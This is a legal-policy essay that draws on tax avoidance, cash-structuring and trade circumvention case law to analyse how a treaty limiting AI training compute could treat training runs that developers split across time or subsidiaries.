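The American doctrine begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in a company called Monitor. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the proceeds, but if United had transferred them directly to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Shareholders owed no such tax on stock they received in a corporate "reorganization", which the statute defined to include a transfer of assets from one company to another under the same owner's control.

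On 18 September 1928 Gregory set up a new company, Averill. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own stock to Gregory. On 24 September Averill dissolved and passed the Monitor shares to her. She sold them at once for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain, which was taxed less than a dividend.

The Court agreed with Gregory that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, and that her motive would not matter if a real reorganisation had taken place. It ruled against her because the statute meant the reorganisation of a business, and Averill had no business and did nothing in its six days except pass on the shares.

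A tribunal could use the same reasoning against a developer who stops a run at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, gives the checkpoint to a subsidiary created that week, and has the subsidiary resume the same program the next morning. The subsidiary's only function would be to make one run look like two. *Gregory* is less useful against the June run in the two-run example, because that run did real work on the model.

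### Three tests for joining steps

Later courts developed the step-transaction doctrine, under which a court treats formally separate steps as a single transaction if they are parts of one whole. Courts have no agreed way to decide when they are. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), the U.S. Tax Court described three alternative tests, which differ in how firmly the steps must have been tied together at the start.

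The binding commitment test is the narrowest of the tests for joining divided transactions, and its leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Commissioner v. Gordon*, involves a numerical threshold. Pacific Telephone had moved its business in three north-western states into a new company. It gave its shareholders rights to buy about 57 per cent of the new company's stock cheaply in 1961, and offered them the other 43 per cent in 1963. Shareholders could avoid tax on the 1961 bargain only if "the distribution" included at least 80 per cent of the stock, so they asked the Court to add the two offers together.

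The Court refused because Pacific had told shareholders in 1961 only that it expected to offer the rest within about three years. The Court said that nobody should have to wait indefinitely to find out how the law treats a transaction, and that one transaction counts as the first step of another only if there is a binding commitment to take the later steps.

Under this test, a tribunal would ask whether the developer was already legally obliged in January to carry out the June run, for example by a contract to deliver a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Documents that exist before June would settle the question, so developers and inspectors could both know in advance whether the runs count as one. But a developer who plans both runs internally has made no contract, so the test would not join them. The Court of Claims observed in *King Enterprises v. United States* (1969) that the doctrine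 would be "a dead letter" if it applied only to people who had bound themselves.

Under the looser interdependence test, a court asks whether the first step would have been pointless without the later ones. *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982), decided by the federal court of appeals for the Seventh Circuit, concerned restaurant owners who wanted to sell to McDonald's for cash, while McDonald's wanted to pay in stock for accounting reasons. They agreed that the owners would take stock and that McDonald's would include it in a public sale planned for June 1973. The businesses merged on 1 April, McDonald's postponed the sale because its share price was weak, and the owners sold almost all their stock on 3 October.

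The merger was free of immediate tax only if the owners kept a real stake in the combined business. The Tax Court had treated the merger and the owners' sale of their stake as separate because nothing obliged the owners to sell. The Seventh Circuit reversed this decision, saying that the merger would certainly not have taken place without the guarantee that they could sell.

The question for the January run is whether it would have been worth doing without the June run. Often it would, because a checkpoint trained on 10 trillion tokens is already a working model. The Tax Court treated steps as separate for a similar reason in a 2010 case about a conservation group with options to buy three parcels of land. According to Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, the group could have exercised any one option alone, depending on how much money Congress provided.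 An accuser would need evidence that the January model was unfinished, such as a network far too large to train usefully on 10 trillion tokens.

The broadest test is the end result test, under which a court joins steps that the parties intended from the outset as parts of a single transaction. In *King Enterprises*, Minute Maid bought the shares of Tenco, a maker of instant coffee, in September 1959 and merged Tenco into itself the following spring. No contract required the merger, and no document from before the purchase recorded a plan for one. The court inferred a plan because Minute Maid's officers had already discussed merging their subsidiaries, its general counsel favoured the idea, and the merger saved about $50,000 in duplicate costs and brought large tax advantages.

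A tribunal using this test would examine budgets, internal messages and chip reservations for June to determine what the developer intended in January. The test covers a developer who deliberately splits one planned run in two, but not one who decides in May to improve a finished model.

*Penrod* shows how fine the distinction can be. Jack Penrod and three relatives exchanged their McDonald's restaurants for McDonald's stock in May 1975 and sold 90 per cent of it in January 1976. The tax authority argued that they had always meant to sell, partly because Penrod was planning a rival chain called Wuv's. The Tax Court concluded that the family did not intend to sell when they made the exchange, so neither of the two broader tests applied. They could have demanded a public sale from August but waited until November, after the price had risen from about $44 to $58. In October, Penrod's representative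 had told a bank that Penrod would keep about $2 million of the stock.

The owners in the Seventh Circuit case sold six months after their merger, and the Penrods sold eight months after theirs. Despite the similar gaps, the courts reached opposite results because they found that the owners had different intentions when they merged. On this approach, the two months between the end of the January run and the June run would do little to determine whether the runs count as one.

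Good reasons for taking steps separately don't always stop a court from joining them. In *Associated Wholesale Grocers v. United States* (1991), the Tenth Circuit applied the step transaction doctrine to the liquidation of a subsidiary, although the taxpayer argued that the liquidation had a business purpose. Courts can also join steps taken by different legal persons. In *Redwing Carriers v. Tomlinson* (1968), a trucking group had sold old trucks through one company and bought new ones through another, and the Fifth Circuit treated the arrangement as a single trade-in.

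### When joining helps the accused

Taxpayers can also invoke the doctrine. The taxpayer wanted the steps joined in both *King Enterprises* and the Seventh Circuit case, and in *Commissioner v. Clark* (1989) the taxpayer won because the U.S. Supreme Court considered the transaction as a whole. Donald Clark had sold his company for 300,000 shares in the buyer plus $3.25 million in cash. The tax authority wanted to treat the cash as a dividend paid by his own company before the sale. The Court said that linked steps in an integrated transaction may not be considered apart from it, and that Clark would have received no cash without the sale. He paid tax on the cash at the capital gains rate.

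Under the Scher draft, a developer could itself ask a tribunal to count its runs as one. Suppose it trains a model in January and June, using 3 × 10^23 FLOP each time. If the runs are separate, the June run is post-training and uses three times the 10^23 limit. If they are one pre-training run, the total is 6 × 10^23, which is below the 10^24 limit. A tribunal that had joined runs against other developers would have to explain any refusal to join these.

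### Combining steps without inventing them

American courts will combine steps that took place, but they generally refuse to replace them with steps that never happened. Philip Grove, the majority owner of a construction company, gave some of its shares to his old university most years from 1954 and kept the right to any income from them for life. A year or two after each gift, the university offered the shares to Grove's company, which bought them. The university invested the money on the advice of Grove's investment adviser and paid Grove the income.

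In *Grove v. Commissioner* (1973), Grove had given company shares to a university, and the company had then bought them from the university. The tax authority argued that the company had in substance bought the shares from Grove, who had then given the university the cash. The Second Circuit majority rejected this because the gifts were real and the university had never promised to sell. It quoted an earlier ruling that the step transaction doctrine, which treats linked steps as one transaction, "cannot generate events which never took place". Judge Oakes dissented. He thought Grove could count on the sale without any written promise, because the university had offered the shares back every time and Grove controlled the company.

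The Tax Court applied the same limit in *Esmark v. Commissioner* (1988), with a gain of $452,681,864 at stake. Mobil had bought Esmark shares from the public and traded them to Esmark for one of its subsidiaries. The government wanted to tax Esmark as if it had sold the subsidiary for cash and then bought back its own shares. The court said that this treatment "does not simply combine steps; it invents new ones".

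Counting the January and June runs as one passes this test. Both runs happened, one developer carried them out, and the second started from the first run's parameters. A tribunal would fail the test if it counted FLOP that nobody performed. A developer whose better method needs only 5 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that once took 2 × 10^24 has avoided the limit in a practical sense, which may worry the drafters. But the tribunal would have no separate runs to add up to a total above the limit.

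### The British courts' change of approach

British courts first treated pre-planned steps as a single transaction, and later came to ask what each statute covers. In *Ramsay v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (reported in 1982), a farming company with a taxable gain bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. The scheme created two assets and moved value between them, so that the company made an exempt gain on one and claimed a deductible loss on the other. Apart from fees, the company's financial position did not change. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, said that judges could look at a "series or combination of transactions, intended to operate as such". Taken as a whole, the scheme had produced no gain and no loss.

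*Furniss v Dawson* (1984) went further than *Ramsay* by taxing a scheme that had lasting effects. The Dawson family had agreed to sell their companies to a buyer. To postpone the tax, they first exchanged their shares for shares in a new Isle of Man company, which sold the companies to the buyer the same day and kept the money. The Lords still taxed the family as if they had sold directly. Lord Brightman said this treatment required a preordained series of transactions and a step inserted into it with no commercial purpose except avoiding tax.

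In *Craven v White* (1988) the Lords considered how certain the later step must be. The owners of a company had used the same Isle of Man technique while still negotiating with two possible partners, and a sale to one of them followed about a month later. By three votes to two, the Lords refused to join the exchange and the sale. Lord Oliver's test required that, at the time of the first step, there was no practical likelihood that the later steps would not happen.

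A developer who will start the June run only if the January model tests badly would have a good case under *Craven* for counting the runs separately, provided the test result really decides whether the June run happens. In *Scottish Provident* (2004), the parties had deliberately added a small risk that their scheme would fail, so that its success would not be certain. The Lords ignored the risk and treated the scheme as if it would work as planned. A review meeting that always approves the next run should be ignored in the same way.

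On the same day in 2004, the House of Lords decided *Barclays Mercantile v Mawson*, which changed the legal basis for the whole line of cases. A finance company had bought a gas pipeline from the Irish state gas company for about £91 million, leased it back, and claimed tax allowances for the purchase. Most of the price moved through a pre-arranged circle of deposits and never became freely available to the seller. The tax authority argued that the company had not really spent anything.

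The Lords unanimously ruled for the finance company. The statute gave allowances to a trader that spent money on equipment for its trade, and the company had done that. How the seller used the money was irrelevant. The Lords denied that *Ramsay* had created a special rule for avoidance schemes. They adopted a test from a Hong Kong judge, Robert Ribeiro, under which a court decides whether the provisions, "construed purposively, were intended to apply to the transaction, viewed realistically".

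Planning matters less under this approach. If the treaty is meant to limit the total training of a model, the June run counts toward the limit even if nobody had thought of it in January. If the treaty limits each computation that a developer submits for inspection, two runs count separately even if the developer planned both. A tribunal that follows *Mawson* therefore has to answer the same question it faces under the Vienna Convention, which is what the treaty is meant to limit. A pre-arranged plan doesn't decide that question by itself.

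### Making the doctrines more predictable

A developer could reasonably object that nobody can plan around such tests. The Penrods won, while the Seventh Circuit joined the steps of restaurant owners whose dates were similar. The judges in *Craven* split three to two, and courts still confuse the tests. In 2023 the Federal Circuit set aside a ruling in *GSS Holdings (Liberty) v. United States* because the lower court had blended the end result test with a separate inquiry into economic substance, meaning whether a transaction changed anything apart from tax. Such uncertainty costs taxpayers money, but under the Scher draft it could expose a country to attack.

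Legislatures and regulators have answered the objection partly with fixed rules. In 1998 the US Treasury issued regulations under which former owners' later sales to unrelated buyers no longer affect whether a merger qualifies for tax-free treatment. A court deciding the Penrods' case today would not need to work out what they intended.

In 1997 Congress adopted a rebuttable presumption for companies that split off a subsidiary. If buyers acquire half or more of either company within two years before or after the split, the acquisition and the split count as parts of one plan unless the company proves otherwise. If a training treaty used a similar window, the June run would fall well inside it, and the developer would have to show that it decided on that run independently.

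General anti-abuse statutes also give courts an express mandate. In 2010 Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction is treated as having economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial non-tax purpose for it.

In April 2026 a divided Tenth Circuit applied this section to Liberty Global, a telecommunications group. According to the law firm Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026), the group had carried out a four-step internal restructuring, Project Soy, to generate $2.4 billion of foreign earnings and claim a deduction. The government had asked the trial court to disregard the first three steps under the economic substance doctrine. Tax Notes' *Economic Substance Doctrine Applies in Liberty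 Global Refund Suit* records that the government relied on the step-transaction doctrine in the alternative.

Liberty Global argued that each step complied with the letter of the code, just as the developer would argue that neither run exceeded 10^24 FLOP. The majority answered that the "transaction" was all four "tightly integrated" steps, and that one ordinary step could not protect the rest. The ruling is weaker support for an accuser than it looks, because Liberty Global had conceded that its first three steps changed nothing and served no substantial non-tax purpose, and the developer would not concede either point about the June run. Covington points out that, because of those concessions, the appeal concerned whether the doctrine was relevant, and the court did not explore how its two conditions apply in a contested case.

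The UK's general anti-abuse rule, from 2013, has a stricter test. It covers arrangements that have tax avoidance as a main purpose, but only if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The tax authority must prove this, and must first ask an independent panel for its opinion.

Canada's rule makes joining steps much easier. A series of transactions includes any related transaction completed "in contemplation of" the series, and in *Copthorne Holdings v. Canada* (2011) the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that a later transaction can be in contemplation of an earlier series. The court counted a payment to shareholders as part of an earlier reorganisation because the payment made use of what the reorganisation had preserved, although the group had not settled on the payment when it reorganised. Under that wording, the June run would belong with the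 January run because it loaded the January checkpoint. But the taxpayer can avoid Canada's rule by showing that gaining a tax benefit was not one of the main purposes of any transaction in the series, and the tax authority must show that the result abuses the statute. A treaty that borrowed the definition without these conditions would join nearly all later training to earlier runs.

### The principal purpose test in tax treaties

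The nearest international equivalent is in tax treaties. In 2016 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sponsored a Multilateral Instrument that amends many bilateral tax treaties at once. Its principal purpose test denies a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless granting it would accord with the object and purpose of the relevant provisions. The tax authority need not prove that the benefit was the only purpose, or even the main one. Governments that joined the instrument had to meet a minimum standard, and nearly all of them chose this test to meet it.

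The OECD's commentary on its model tax treaty gives two examples that are relevant to limits. In one, a company wins a contract to build a power plant over 22 months in a country whose treaty lets it tax a foreign builder only if the project lasts more than 12 months. During negotiations, the parties divide the work into two 11-month contracts, one with the company and the other with its newly formed subsidiary. Without other facts, the OECD considers it reasonable to conclude that avoiding the threshold was a principal purpose of the split, so the principal purpose test applies.

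In the other example, a company owns 24 per cent of a foreign firm and buys another 1 per cent, mainly because a 25 per cent holding qualifies for a lower tax on dividends. The OECD would allow the lower rate because the threshold is arbitrary and a company that really meets it gets what the treaty intended. For the same reason, a developer who designs a single model to use 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP has done nothing wrong, even if the limit was the only reason for that design.

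When a court denies a tax treaty benefit, the country's ordinary tax law applies and the tax falls due. A training limit, however, has no ordinary law to fall back on, because states are free to train unless the treaty prohibits it. Only the limit's exceptions, such as the one for medical technology in the Scher draft, work like tax treaty benefits.

Courts have only begun to apply the test and its relatives, and the decisions of 2025 and 2026 depend heavily on their facts:

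- *European Union.* In *Nordcurrent* (April 2025) the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar anti-abuse rule for dividends within corporate groups, under which an arrangement may comprise several steps. Lithuania had refused to exempt dividends from a British subsidiary that it regarded as artificial. The Court held that the authorities could not look only at the situation on the dates of payment if the company had been set up for valid commercial reasons, and that the subsidiary's artificiality did not by itself prove an improper tax advantage.
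- *India, aircraft leasing.* In August 2025 a tax tribunal in Mumbai ruled for Irish companies that leased aircraft to an Indian airline. It held that India had not properly brought the principal purpose test into force for the Irish treaty, and that the companies had sound commercial reasons for being in Ireland in any case.
- *India, Flipkart.* In January 2026 the Supreme Court of India ruled against the investment firm Tiger Global, which had held its stake in the retailer Flipkart through companies in Mauritius and claimed treaty protection on its sale to Walmart. The court relied on India's domestic anti-avoidance rule and refused to treat the companies' Mauritian residence certificates as conclusive.

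None of these courts had to decide whether quantities from separate steps count toward one limit. The *Nordcurrent* judgment still gives the developer some help, because an accuser who insists on looking at the whole lineage would also have to consider the reasons for the January run itself.

### Adding up months on a building site

For building sites, the Multilateral Instrument also has a rule that does not depend on purpose. Under the OECD model, a country may tax a foreign builder's profits if its project there lasts more than twelve months. The OECD's commentary already prevents builders from restarting the twelve-month count by taking a break. If a contractor starts a road on 1 January, stops in November for bad weather, resumes the following February and finishes on 1 June, the project has lasted 17 months.

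Article 14 of the Instrument covers builders who split work among related companies. A company that has spent more than 30 days on a site must add to its own time any other periods of more than 30 days in which closely related companies carried out connected activities there. Companies are closely related if one controls the other or the same persons control both. An interest of more than 50 per cent also makes them closely related.

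Suppose a company works on a factory for eight months and its wholly owned subsidiary then works there for five. Another subsidiary spends 20 days painting, and an unrelated firm that the customer hired separately spends three months on the wiring. The first two periods make 13 months, so both companies pass the twelve-month threshold. The painter's 20 days are too short to count, and the electricians' three months don't count because their firm is unrelated. Adding the periods only determines whether each company has passed the threshold, and doesn't make the parent pay tax on its subsidiary's profits.

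The word "connected" leaves some room for judgment. The OECD's commentary suggests asking whether the same customer signed the contracts, whether one contract followed logically from another, whether the parties would have signed a single contract if tax had not been a factor, and whether the same employees did similar work. Most of these questions have counterparts for training runs, such as whether the same engineers used the same code and similar data.

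A treaty on training could set a similar floor. Thirty days is about 8 per cent of a year, and 8 per cent of the 10^24 limit is 8 × 10^22 FLOP. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and five of its subsidiaries each train it further with 9 × 10^22, every run counts and the total is 1.05 × 10^24, just over the limit. If seven subsidiaries use 7 × 10^22 each, the true total is higher, at 1.09 × 10^24, but none of the subsidiaries' runs counts. In tax law, governments can still apply the general purpose test to builders who exploit the 30-day floor in this way. Many governments opted out of Article 14 altogether and rely on that more flexible test instead of the numerical rule.

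### Cash deposits below $10,000

Banking law combines a mechanical sum with a test of purpose. Under regulations based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, an American bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000. It must also add together cash transactions that it knows are by or for the same person on the same business day. Someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon therefore triggers a report, but someone who makes the second deposit the next day does not.

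Congress closed that gap in 1986 with what is now 31 U.S.C. 5324, which makes it a crime to structure transactions to evade the reporting requirement. The law covers deposits of any size, made on any number of days and at any number of banks. In *United States v. Davenport* (1991), the Seventh Circuit held that structuring one sum of cash is a single offence, however many deposits it involves.

The Scher draft's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP also creates a duty to report. A developer could avoid this duty by dividing a run of 3 × 10^22 FLOP into four runs of 7.5 × 10^21. A structuring rule would make the division unlawful if the developer did it to avoid reporting, and nobody would need to decide whether the four computations were one run.

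A drawback of such a rule is that someone must prove purpose, and perhaps knowledge of the law. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and came back with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than that amount. A jury convicted him of structuring.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's structuring conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only "willful" violations, and the Court held that the government must prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, as well as that he meant to avoid the reports. Justice Ginsburg pointed out that people might break up cash transactions for reasons that are not obviously wicked, such as fear of burglary or of a tax audit. Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring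 that September. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to evade the reporting requirement, but no longer that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

Ratzlaf's defence would matter most in national criminal laws enforcing a training treaty. A state can usually breach a treaty without knowing it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

Requiring a purpose to evade did little to protect innocent people when officials could infer that purpose from a pattern of deposits. The tax authority used the structuring law to seize money from small businesses, and in 2017 the Treasury's inspector for tax administration reported that about nine in ten of the seizure cases it examined involved money from legal sources. Andrew Clyde, who owned a gun shop in Georgia, lost about $940,000 in a seizure and recovered most of it. He had kept his deposits below $10,000 because his insurance covered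 no more than that in cash outside the shop. In 2019 Congress barred the tax authority from seizing money for structuring unless the money comes from an illegal source or someone structured it to conceal another crime. A small laboratory whose chips take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP might produce a pattern like Clyde's in its training runs for equally ordinary reasons.

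## How trade law treats goods altered or assembled to avoid duties

Trade officials face a problem similar to the split training run. An exporter who owes a duty on a finished product can ship it in pieces, or have someone else finish it, and then point out that nothing in the shipment matches the legal description. While tax judges look at plans and at what each step achieved apart from tax, trade officials mostly ask how much of the finished product existed before the last step. In Europe, they decide this partly by fixed percentages. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main trade treaties, has also heard disputes about whether a state treated too many separate things as one or got around a limit on quantity.

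### What an anti-dumping duty covers

A company dumps a product when it exports it for less than its normal value, usually the price in its home market. An anti-dumping duty offsets the difference. According to EUR-Lex's summary *Anti-dumping measures*, the European Union imposes one only if the imports are dumped, the dumping injures EU industry, and the duty is not against the EU's interest. In the United States, the Commerce Department measures the dumping and the International Trade Commission decides whether the imports have injured an American industry. Countervailing duties, which offset foreign subsidies, follow a similar procedure.

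Every such duty applies only to goods that fit a written description and come from a named country. Officials investigated only those goods, so they have no finding of injury about anything else. Exporters have four main ways around the description. If the EU puts a duty on bicycles from one country, a manufacturer there can ship frames, wheels and gears to a workshop inside the EU, where a few workers bolt them together. It can send nearly complete bicycles to a neighbouring country for the last step. It can change the bicycle slightly so that it no longer fits the description. It can also bring out a new kind of vehicle that nobody sold when officials wrote the description.

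### The American factors

Congress added rules against all four practices to the Tariff Act in 1988 because it was concerned that circumvention was increasing (Dunn, 2026). The rules are now in the U.S. Code under *Prevention of circumvention of antidumping and countervailing duty orders* (2023).

Commerce may extend a duty to parts imported for assembly in the United States under four conditions. The finished goods must be of the same class or kind as the dutiable ones, the parts must come from the country named in the order, the assembly must be "minor or insignificant", and the parts must make up a significant portion of the total value. To decide whether assembly is minor, Commerce looks at the investment, research and production facilities in the United States, the nature of the process, and whether the processing adds only a small share of the value. It also considers whether sourcing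 patterns changed, whether the parts exporter and the assembler are affiliated, and whether imports of parts rose after the investigation began. The test for goods completed in a third country is nearly the same, but Commerce must also decide that action is appropriate to prevent evasion.

A duty also applies to goods "altered in form or appearance in minor respects", even if the change moves them into another tariff category. For products developed after the investigation began, Commerce compares the new product with the original on physical characteristics, buyers' expectations, ultimate use, sales channels and advertising. Extra functions don't exclude a new product from the order unless they are its primary use and account for more than a significant proportion of its production cost.

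These provisions set no numerical threshold and don't require proof that the exporter meant to avoid the duty. As a check on officials, however, Commerce must, for example, notify the International Trade Commission before it extends an order to a later product with a significant technological advance. The Commission can then advise whether the extension would contradict its finding of injury. A training treaty could similarly have technical experts advise whether a model built in pieces belongs to the class of models the limit was written for.

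Much depends on what officials compare the last step with. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent describes an appeal by Al Ghurair, a company in the United Arab Emirates that re-rolled Chinese steel and exported the finished product to the United States. The company objected that the Commerce Department had compared its re-rolling with the entire Chinese process, from the blast furnace onward. The Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for trade cases, accepted the comparison. Any final step looks small next to a whole production chain, and so would a fine-tuning run if officials compared it with everything that had gone into the model.

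### The European percentages

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/1036* (2016), which remains in force with amendments, takes a more numerical approach to assembly. Its Article 13 defines circumvention as a change in the pattern of trade that comes from a practice with insufficient economic justification other than the duty, and that causes injury or undermines the duty's effect. Besides assembly, the article names slight modification, shipment through third countries, and rerouting sales through a producer with a lower individual duty (Coppo, 2023).

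An assembly operation counts as circumvention under *Article 13 Circumvention* only if it meets all of the article's conditions. It must have started or grown substantially since the investigation began, or just before, and must use parts from the country subject to the duty. Those parts must make up at least 60 per cent of the value of all the parts, and the operation must add value of no more than 25 per cent of the manufacturing cost. Officials must also find that the assembled goods undermine the duty through their prices or quantities, and must have evidence of dumping.

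Suppose the EU puts a 40 per cent duty on bicycles, and the exporter opens a workshop in the EU a month after the investigation begins. Each bicycle uses parts worth €100, of which €70, or 70 per cent, come from the country subject to the duty. The workshop adds €20 in labour and other costs, which is 16.7 per cent of the €120 manufacturing cost. Both value conditions for circumvention are therefore met. If the other conditions also hold, the EU can extend the duty to the imported parts, which would cost the exporter €28 a bicycle. The exporter could avoid this by buying €11 more of its parts elsewhere, which would cut the share to 59 per cent, or by doing enough extra work in the EU to raise the added value to €34, which would be 25.4 per cent of the manufacturing cost.

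FLOP would suit this arithmetic better than euros do, because nobody has to decide what a part is worth. But copying the rule would give strange results. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and later adds 9 × 10^22. The second run supplies about 9 per cent of the total, so a trade official would treat it as a minor change to an existing product and count the two runs together. In the January and June example, the June run supplies half the total, so the official would treat it as real manufacturing and count it separately.

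Exempting substantial assembly work makes sense for bicycles, because governments want to encourage such work in the EU and it gives the product a new origin. A substantial second training run, however, makes the model more capable, which is what the drafters of a training limit fear. A treaty could use a fixed share calculated from records, as the trade rule does, but it would have to count large additions as part of the original run, as well as small ones.

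### Steel rod 0.25 millimetres too thin

*Deacero v. United States* is the nearest parallel in trade law to a training run set just below a limit. In 2002 the US Commerce Department imposed an anti-dumping duty on steel wire rod from Mexico and five other countries, covering rod 5.00 mm or more but less than 19.00 mm in diameter. The Mexican manufacturer Deacero, which faced a rate of 20.11 per cent, then invested in making 4.75 mm rod and exported it to the United States.

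Commerce found that the thin rod was a minor alteration of the rod the order covered. The U.S. Court of International Trade disagreed, relying on *Wheatland* (1998), a case about an order that expressly excluded several kinds of pipe. Extending that order to the excluded pipe would have put duties on goods deliberately left out of the injury investigation. Deacero also argued that thin rod had been on sale in Japan in 1998, so the American producers knew of it and could have included it. Commerce reversed itself under protest.

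The Federal Circuit (2016) reinstated Commerce's original finding. It held that stating a range of diameters did not expressly exclude everything outside the range, because a rule on minor alterations would be meaningless if it reached only goods that the order already covered. Sales of thinner rod in Japan didn't matter, because nobody in the investigated countries made rod thinner than 5.5 mm when the petition was filed. The court compared the case with *Nippon Steel* (2000), in which Commerce could investigate steel with slightly more boron than the order's limit of 0.0008 per cent. To decide whether a change is minor, Commerce compares physical characteristics, users' expectations, end use, sales channels and the cost of the change relative to the product's value.

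A run of 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP is 5 per cent below the limit in the Scher draft, just as Deacero's rod was 5 per cent thinner than the minimum. The argument that the run is a minor alteration of a prohibited one is still weak, for two reasons. First, Commerce acted under a statute that required it to look past the literal words, and the Scher draft has no such rule for runs. Second, the 5.00 mm minimum served a different purpose from the Scher limit. The American producers said in their petition that 5.5 mm was the smallest diameter rolled in significant commercial quantities, and the industry standard allowed that size to vary by 0.40 mm, down to 5.10 mm. Their minimum was therefore just below any size they expected to encounter. The Scher limit separates prohibited runs from permitted ones, and the draft sets up a system for approving runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Leaving those runs out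 of the prohibition is much closer to the deliberate omission in *Wheatland*.

*Deacero* fits better where a developer changes something other than the amount of training. Article II of the draft already covers one such change, a different number format, through its 16-bit conversion. A new method of building models that didn't quite "optimize" parameters would resemble the later-developed products in the American statute, and a treaty could cover it in the same way.

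The proceeding that followed *Deacero* raises the question of where such reasoning stops. In *Carbon and Certain Alloy Steel Wire Rod from Mexico* (2019), the U.S. Department of Commerce found that Deacero's rod thinner than 4.75 mm was circumventing the same order. The parties disputed whether Commerce could include rod thinner than 4.4 mm merely to prevent future circumvention, but the finding contains no lower limit. If a tribunal treated 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP as equivalent to 10^24, it would soon have to decide whether 9 × 10^23 was equivalent too.

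### Mexican wire and American mesh

Deacero was involved in another circumvention ruling in March 2026, this time about assembly. Since 2021, the United States has had duties on Mexican welded wire mesh, a grid of steel wires that builders put in concrete. Deacero shipped plain wire, which the duties didn't cover, and the wire was made into mesh in the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce concluded in *Standard Steel Welded Wire Mesh from Mexico* (2026) that this circumvented the duties. It found that Impulsora, another Mexican wire producer, had not circumvented them, but it still extended the duties to any Mexican company's wire that ends up as covered mesh.

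Plain wire has other uses, so customs officers can't tell by looking at a coil whether the duty applies. Commerce therefore lets an importer avoid the duty deposit by certifying that the wire will not become covered mesh. The importer must upload the certificate with the mill's paperwork and the invoice, and keep the records for at least five years after the last shipment. Agents can't sign for it. Without a valid certificate, importers deposit duties at the mesh rates, which are 22.01 and 1.03 per cent for companies without rates of their own.

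A checkpoint, like a coil of wire, can be a finished product or the raw material for something else. A tribunal that tries to determine which one the developer intended in January has to guess. A treaty could instead require the developer to declare that nobody will train the checkpoint further without counting the FLOP already used to train it. If the developer then broke that declaration with a run in June, an inspector would only have to prove that the run used the checkpoint.

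Commerce also considered a company's record when deciding when the deposits would start. For wire imported by Deacero's American affiliate, they applied from 2 April 2024, the day Commerce published a preliminary finding that Deacero was circumventing a separate order on wire strand. For other companies, they applied from 16 September 2025, the date of the preliminary finding on mesh. Commerce normally starts deposits when it announces the inquiry, but it chose this later date because its finding was based only on Deacero's behaviour.

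The mesh orders themselves cover some small alterations, including mesh one grid square longer or wider than the listed sizes and mesh made with somewhat thicker wire. By drafting them this way, officials avoided a later argument over what counts as a minor alteration.

### Europe's first assembly rule and the missing treaty text

American and European officials apply these rules under national or EU law. At the international level, governments have failed to agree on any.

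In 1987 the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted an early assembly rule against what officials called screwdriver plants, many of them Japanese. If a factory in Europe used parts mainly from a country whose finished product was subject to an anti-dumping duty, the Community charged a duty on the goods leaving the factory. The threshold was effectively 60 per cent of the parts, which the EU still uses. Japan complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO later took over.

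In *EEC – Parts and Components* (1990), a GATT panel ruled for Japan. The charge fell on goods already inside the Community, so it was an internal tax, and GATT forbids higher internal taxes on imported products than on similar domestic ones. The Community relied on an exception for measures necessary to secure compliance with lawful regulations. The panel held that the exception covers measures that enforce obligations, not those that merely help achieve a regulation's objectives. The exception therefore didn't cover the charge, because a company that assembled photocopiers in Europe had broken no anti-dumping rule.

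A state accused of splitting a training run would quote that distinction. It would argue that if the treaty obliges states to keep each run below 10^24 FLOP, two smaller runs defeat the treaty's objective without breaching an obligation. But the panel was interpreting a narrow exception, which the Community needed to excuse a tax that GATT otherwise prohibited. The accusing state would rely on the treaty's limit itself and argue that the two computations are one run, so the panel's reasoning wouldn't settle the claim.

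A 1991 draft text from the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the WTO, contained rules on circumventing anti-dumping duties. A ministerial decision in the package concluded in December 1993 recorded that negotiators had been "unable to agree on specific text" and passed the problem to a WTO committee, which has not produced one. The United States and the EU kept their own rules, the American ones based on factors and the EU's on percentages. If an AI treaty left each government to decide how to count training runs, the same checkpoint history could likewise be lawful in one country and a breach in another.

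### When China charged parts as whole cars

*China – Auto Parts* (2008) is the most direct test of a rule that joins separate consignments. When China entered the WTO in 2001, it accepted ceilings on its tariffs that averaged 25 per cent for complete vehicles and 10 per cent for parts. A carmaker could therefore pay less by importing parts and assembling the car in China. From April 2005 China charged 25 per cent on all the imported parts in any vehicle model that passed one of several thresholds. The WTO's *China – Measures Affecting Imports of Automobile Parts* (2008), the decision on appeal, sets them out:

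- an imported body and an imported engine;
- an imported body or engine, plus at least three other major assemblies, such as the transmission, the steering system or the brakes;
- at least five major assemblies other than the body and engine;
- imported parts worth at least 60 per cent of the price of the vehicle;
- a kit containing all or nearly all the parts of a vehicle.

China delayed the 60 per cent test until July 2008 because it was so complex to administer. Under the other rules, a carmaker had to evaluate each model before production, post a bond, undergo a check by a team of experts and declare its output every month. The check was supposed to take a month but could take years.

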